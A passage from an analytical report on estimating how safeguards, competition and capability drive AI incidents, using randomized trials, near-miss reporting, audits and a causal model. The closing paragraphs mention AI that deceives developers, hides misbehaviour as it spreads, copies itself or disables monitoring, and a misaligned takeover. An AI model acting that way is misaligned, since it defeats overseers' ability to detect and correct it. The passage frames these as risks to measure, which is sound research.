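A developer could also compare different safeguards on the same model in real use. It could keep its current protections for a randomly chosen half of its accounts and give the other half stricter ones, so nobody would get less protection than before. The developer would need to record how much each group used the model and have reviewers judge cases of misuse without knowing which group the account belonged to. This design would rule out differences in capability, customers or date as explanations for the results. The experiment would not show whether blocked users went to another company.

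Such evidence is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that important gaps remain in what is known about how well safeguards work in real use, partly because developers build and release models so quickly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that many safeguards are too new to have a track record.

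Something like this comparison happened by accident in July 2025. According to Stanford HAI, xAI relaxed the safety filters on its chatbot Grok, and shortly afterwards users found that it would produce antisemitic abuse and praise Hitler. xAI removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. The timing makes it likely that relaxing the filters caused the incident, but it doesn't show why xAI relaxed them. The company could have been trying to win users from competitors.

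Another way to separate the causes is to compare companies that run the same open-weight model with different filters, since the model's capability is identical. But the companies may have different customers, and a firm that attracts criminals will have more incidents whatever filter it uses.

Retesting old models would help separate progress in safety from changes in the tests. Suppose a 2024 model failed 5% of that year's safety test, and a 2026 model fails 5% of a harder one. If the 2024 model fails 40% of the harder test, the matching 5% scores hid a large improvement. Researchers would have to test both models under the same conditions, including the number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a single attempt would succeed only about 7%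 of the time.

Re-testing requires developers to preserve old models and their safeguards. Published scores are a poor substitute because there are too few of them. Of seven leading models that Stanford HAI checked, only one had results for more than two of nine safety and responsible-use tests.

Near misses, failures that someone caught before they caused harm, would provide many more cases. Suppose AI agents carry out a million tasks in a year and make 100 dangerous errors. People or monitoring software catch 95, and the other five cause harm. The next year the agents make 200 such errors in a million tasks, and people or software catch 195. An ordinary incident database would show five harms in both years. A record of near misses would show that the agents had become less reliable while oversight had improved.

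If near misses were 20 times as common as incidents and their rates differed between developers by the same ratio, the comparison that took 4.6 years would take about 12 weeks. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting near misses, and Trout and colleagues recommend a similar one for AI. Reports would be much less useful without the number of tasks, because more reports could simply mean more use. Developers would also need a common definition of a near miss, since a company that logs every suspicious action will report more of them than one that logs only serious errors.

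Researchers would also need to know what each developer's policy was. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information, including how a company divides its computing power, records of its decisions and interviews with staff. They also want continuous monitoring, because an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors could use this access to reconstruct what a developer planned before a rival's release and what it did afterwards. Brundage and colleagues think current methods can't achieve their two highest levels of assurance, and only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company.

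### Joining the data in one model

Each of these designs measures a different link between the causes. A simple causal model could join them with two equations, which would apply to each developer in each month:

policy = a₁ × capability + a₂ × competition + a₃ × recent incidents + other influences

log(incidents per use) = b₁ × capability + b₂ × competition − b₃ × policy + other influences

Policy here is a score for how strict the developer's safeguards and testing are. Competition affects incidents by changing policy and in other ways, such as by leading customers to rush new products into use. Incidents then affect later policy, creating a feedback loop. A fuller model would let the effect of policy depend on capability and include the share of incidents that each developer reports.

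Suppose each point on the policy score lowers the natural logarithm of the incident rate by 0.8. Suppose also that one more close rival lowers the score by 0.5 and adds 0.1 to the logarithm in other ways. The rival then raises the logarithm by 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 in total, which raises the incident rate by 65%. If a law kept policy fixed, the same rival would raise the rate by only 11%.

The table shows which data could help estimate each link and what would stay uncertain.

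| Link | Useful data | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Competition to policy | Dates of rivals' unexpected releases; planned and actual testing times | Pressure that every developer feels all the time |
| Capability to policy | Internal test results and the decisions that followed | Whether the developer would have acted anyway |
| Policy to incidents | Random assignment of safeguards; laws | Misuse that moves to other developers |
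| Capability to incidents | Old and new models tested with the same safeguards | How real users and attackers behave |
| Incidents to policy | Dated records of near misses and decisions | Reactions to warning signs before any incident |

Auditors could measure whether a rival's unexpected release led a company to shorten its tests. But this would not reveal the constant pressure on every leading developer, which the history of the 2026 pauses doesn't reveal either.

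Dates help separate the two directions of the feedback loop, since an incident in March cannot result from a rule that a company adopted in April. They help less when companies act before anything goes wrong. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results, so a record of incidents alone would omit the reason for its decision.

A more sophisticated statistical model would not fill these gaps. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a system that monitors an AI in use and continually estimates how much of its risk comes from its data, its hardware and its model. They acknowledge that more than one division may fit the same behaviour, and that the rating method determines how interactions between the three are assigned. A program can always calculate these shares, but justifying them requires suitable data or assumptions.

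### From common incidents to catastrophe

Even perfect estimates of every causal link would cover only incidents that happen often enough to study. Using them to estimate the risk of a catastrophe requires an assumption about how small harms relate to enormous ones.

The simplest assumption is that severe incidents follow the same pattern as mild ones but are rarer. Suppose each tenfold increase in severity makes an incident a tenth as likely. One incident in a million would then be at least a million times as severe as the mildest. But researchers would have to estimate that "tenth" from data, and with the 69 incidents in the earlier comparison, the usual margin of error would run from about a sixth to a seventeenth. Because this error compounds over six tenfold steps, the estimated frequency of incidents at least a million times as severe as the mildest would range from one in 38,000 to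 one in 26 million.

That range still depends on small and large harms following the same pattern, which they may not. Chatbots that give bad advice and criminals who use AI for fraud cause many small harms, while a takeover by misaligned AI might involve systems that behave well until they can no longer be stopped. Ziosi and colleagues warn that past incidents can't represent events that have never happened. In EleutherAI's simulation, uncooperative AI gets better at hiding as it spreads, so recorded misbehaviour could become rarer as the danger grows.

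A policy's effect on common incidents may also differ from its effect on catastrophes. A safeguard that halves everyday misuse could do nothing against a system that deceives its developers. Strict control of a model's weights might prevent few ordinary incidents but a large share of the worst ones. A study could therefore measure exactly how much external forces and institutional choices contribute to common incidents and still be badly wrong about catastrophes. Researchers could learn more by studying steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as whether an AI tries to copy itself or disable monitoring in a controlled test. They would still have to judge how often such attempts would succeed outside the test, and whether people would stop them in time.
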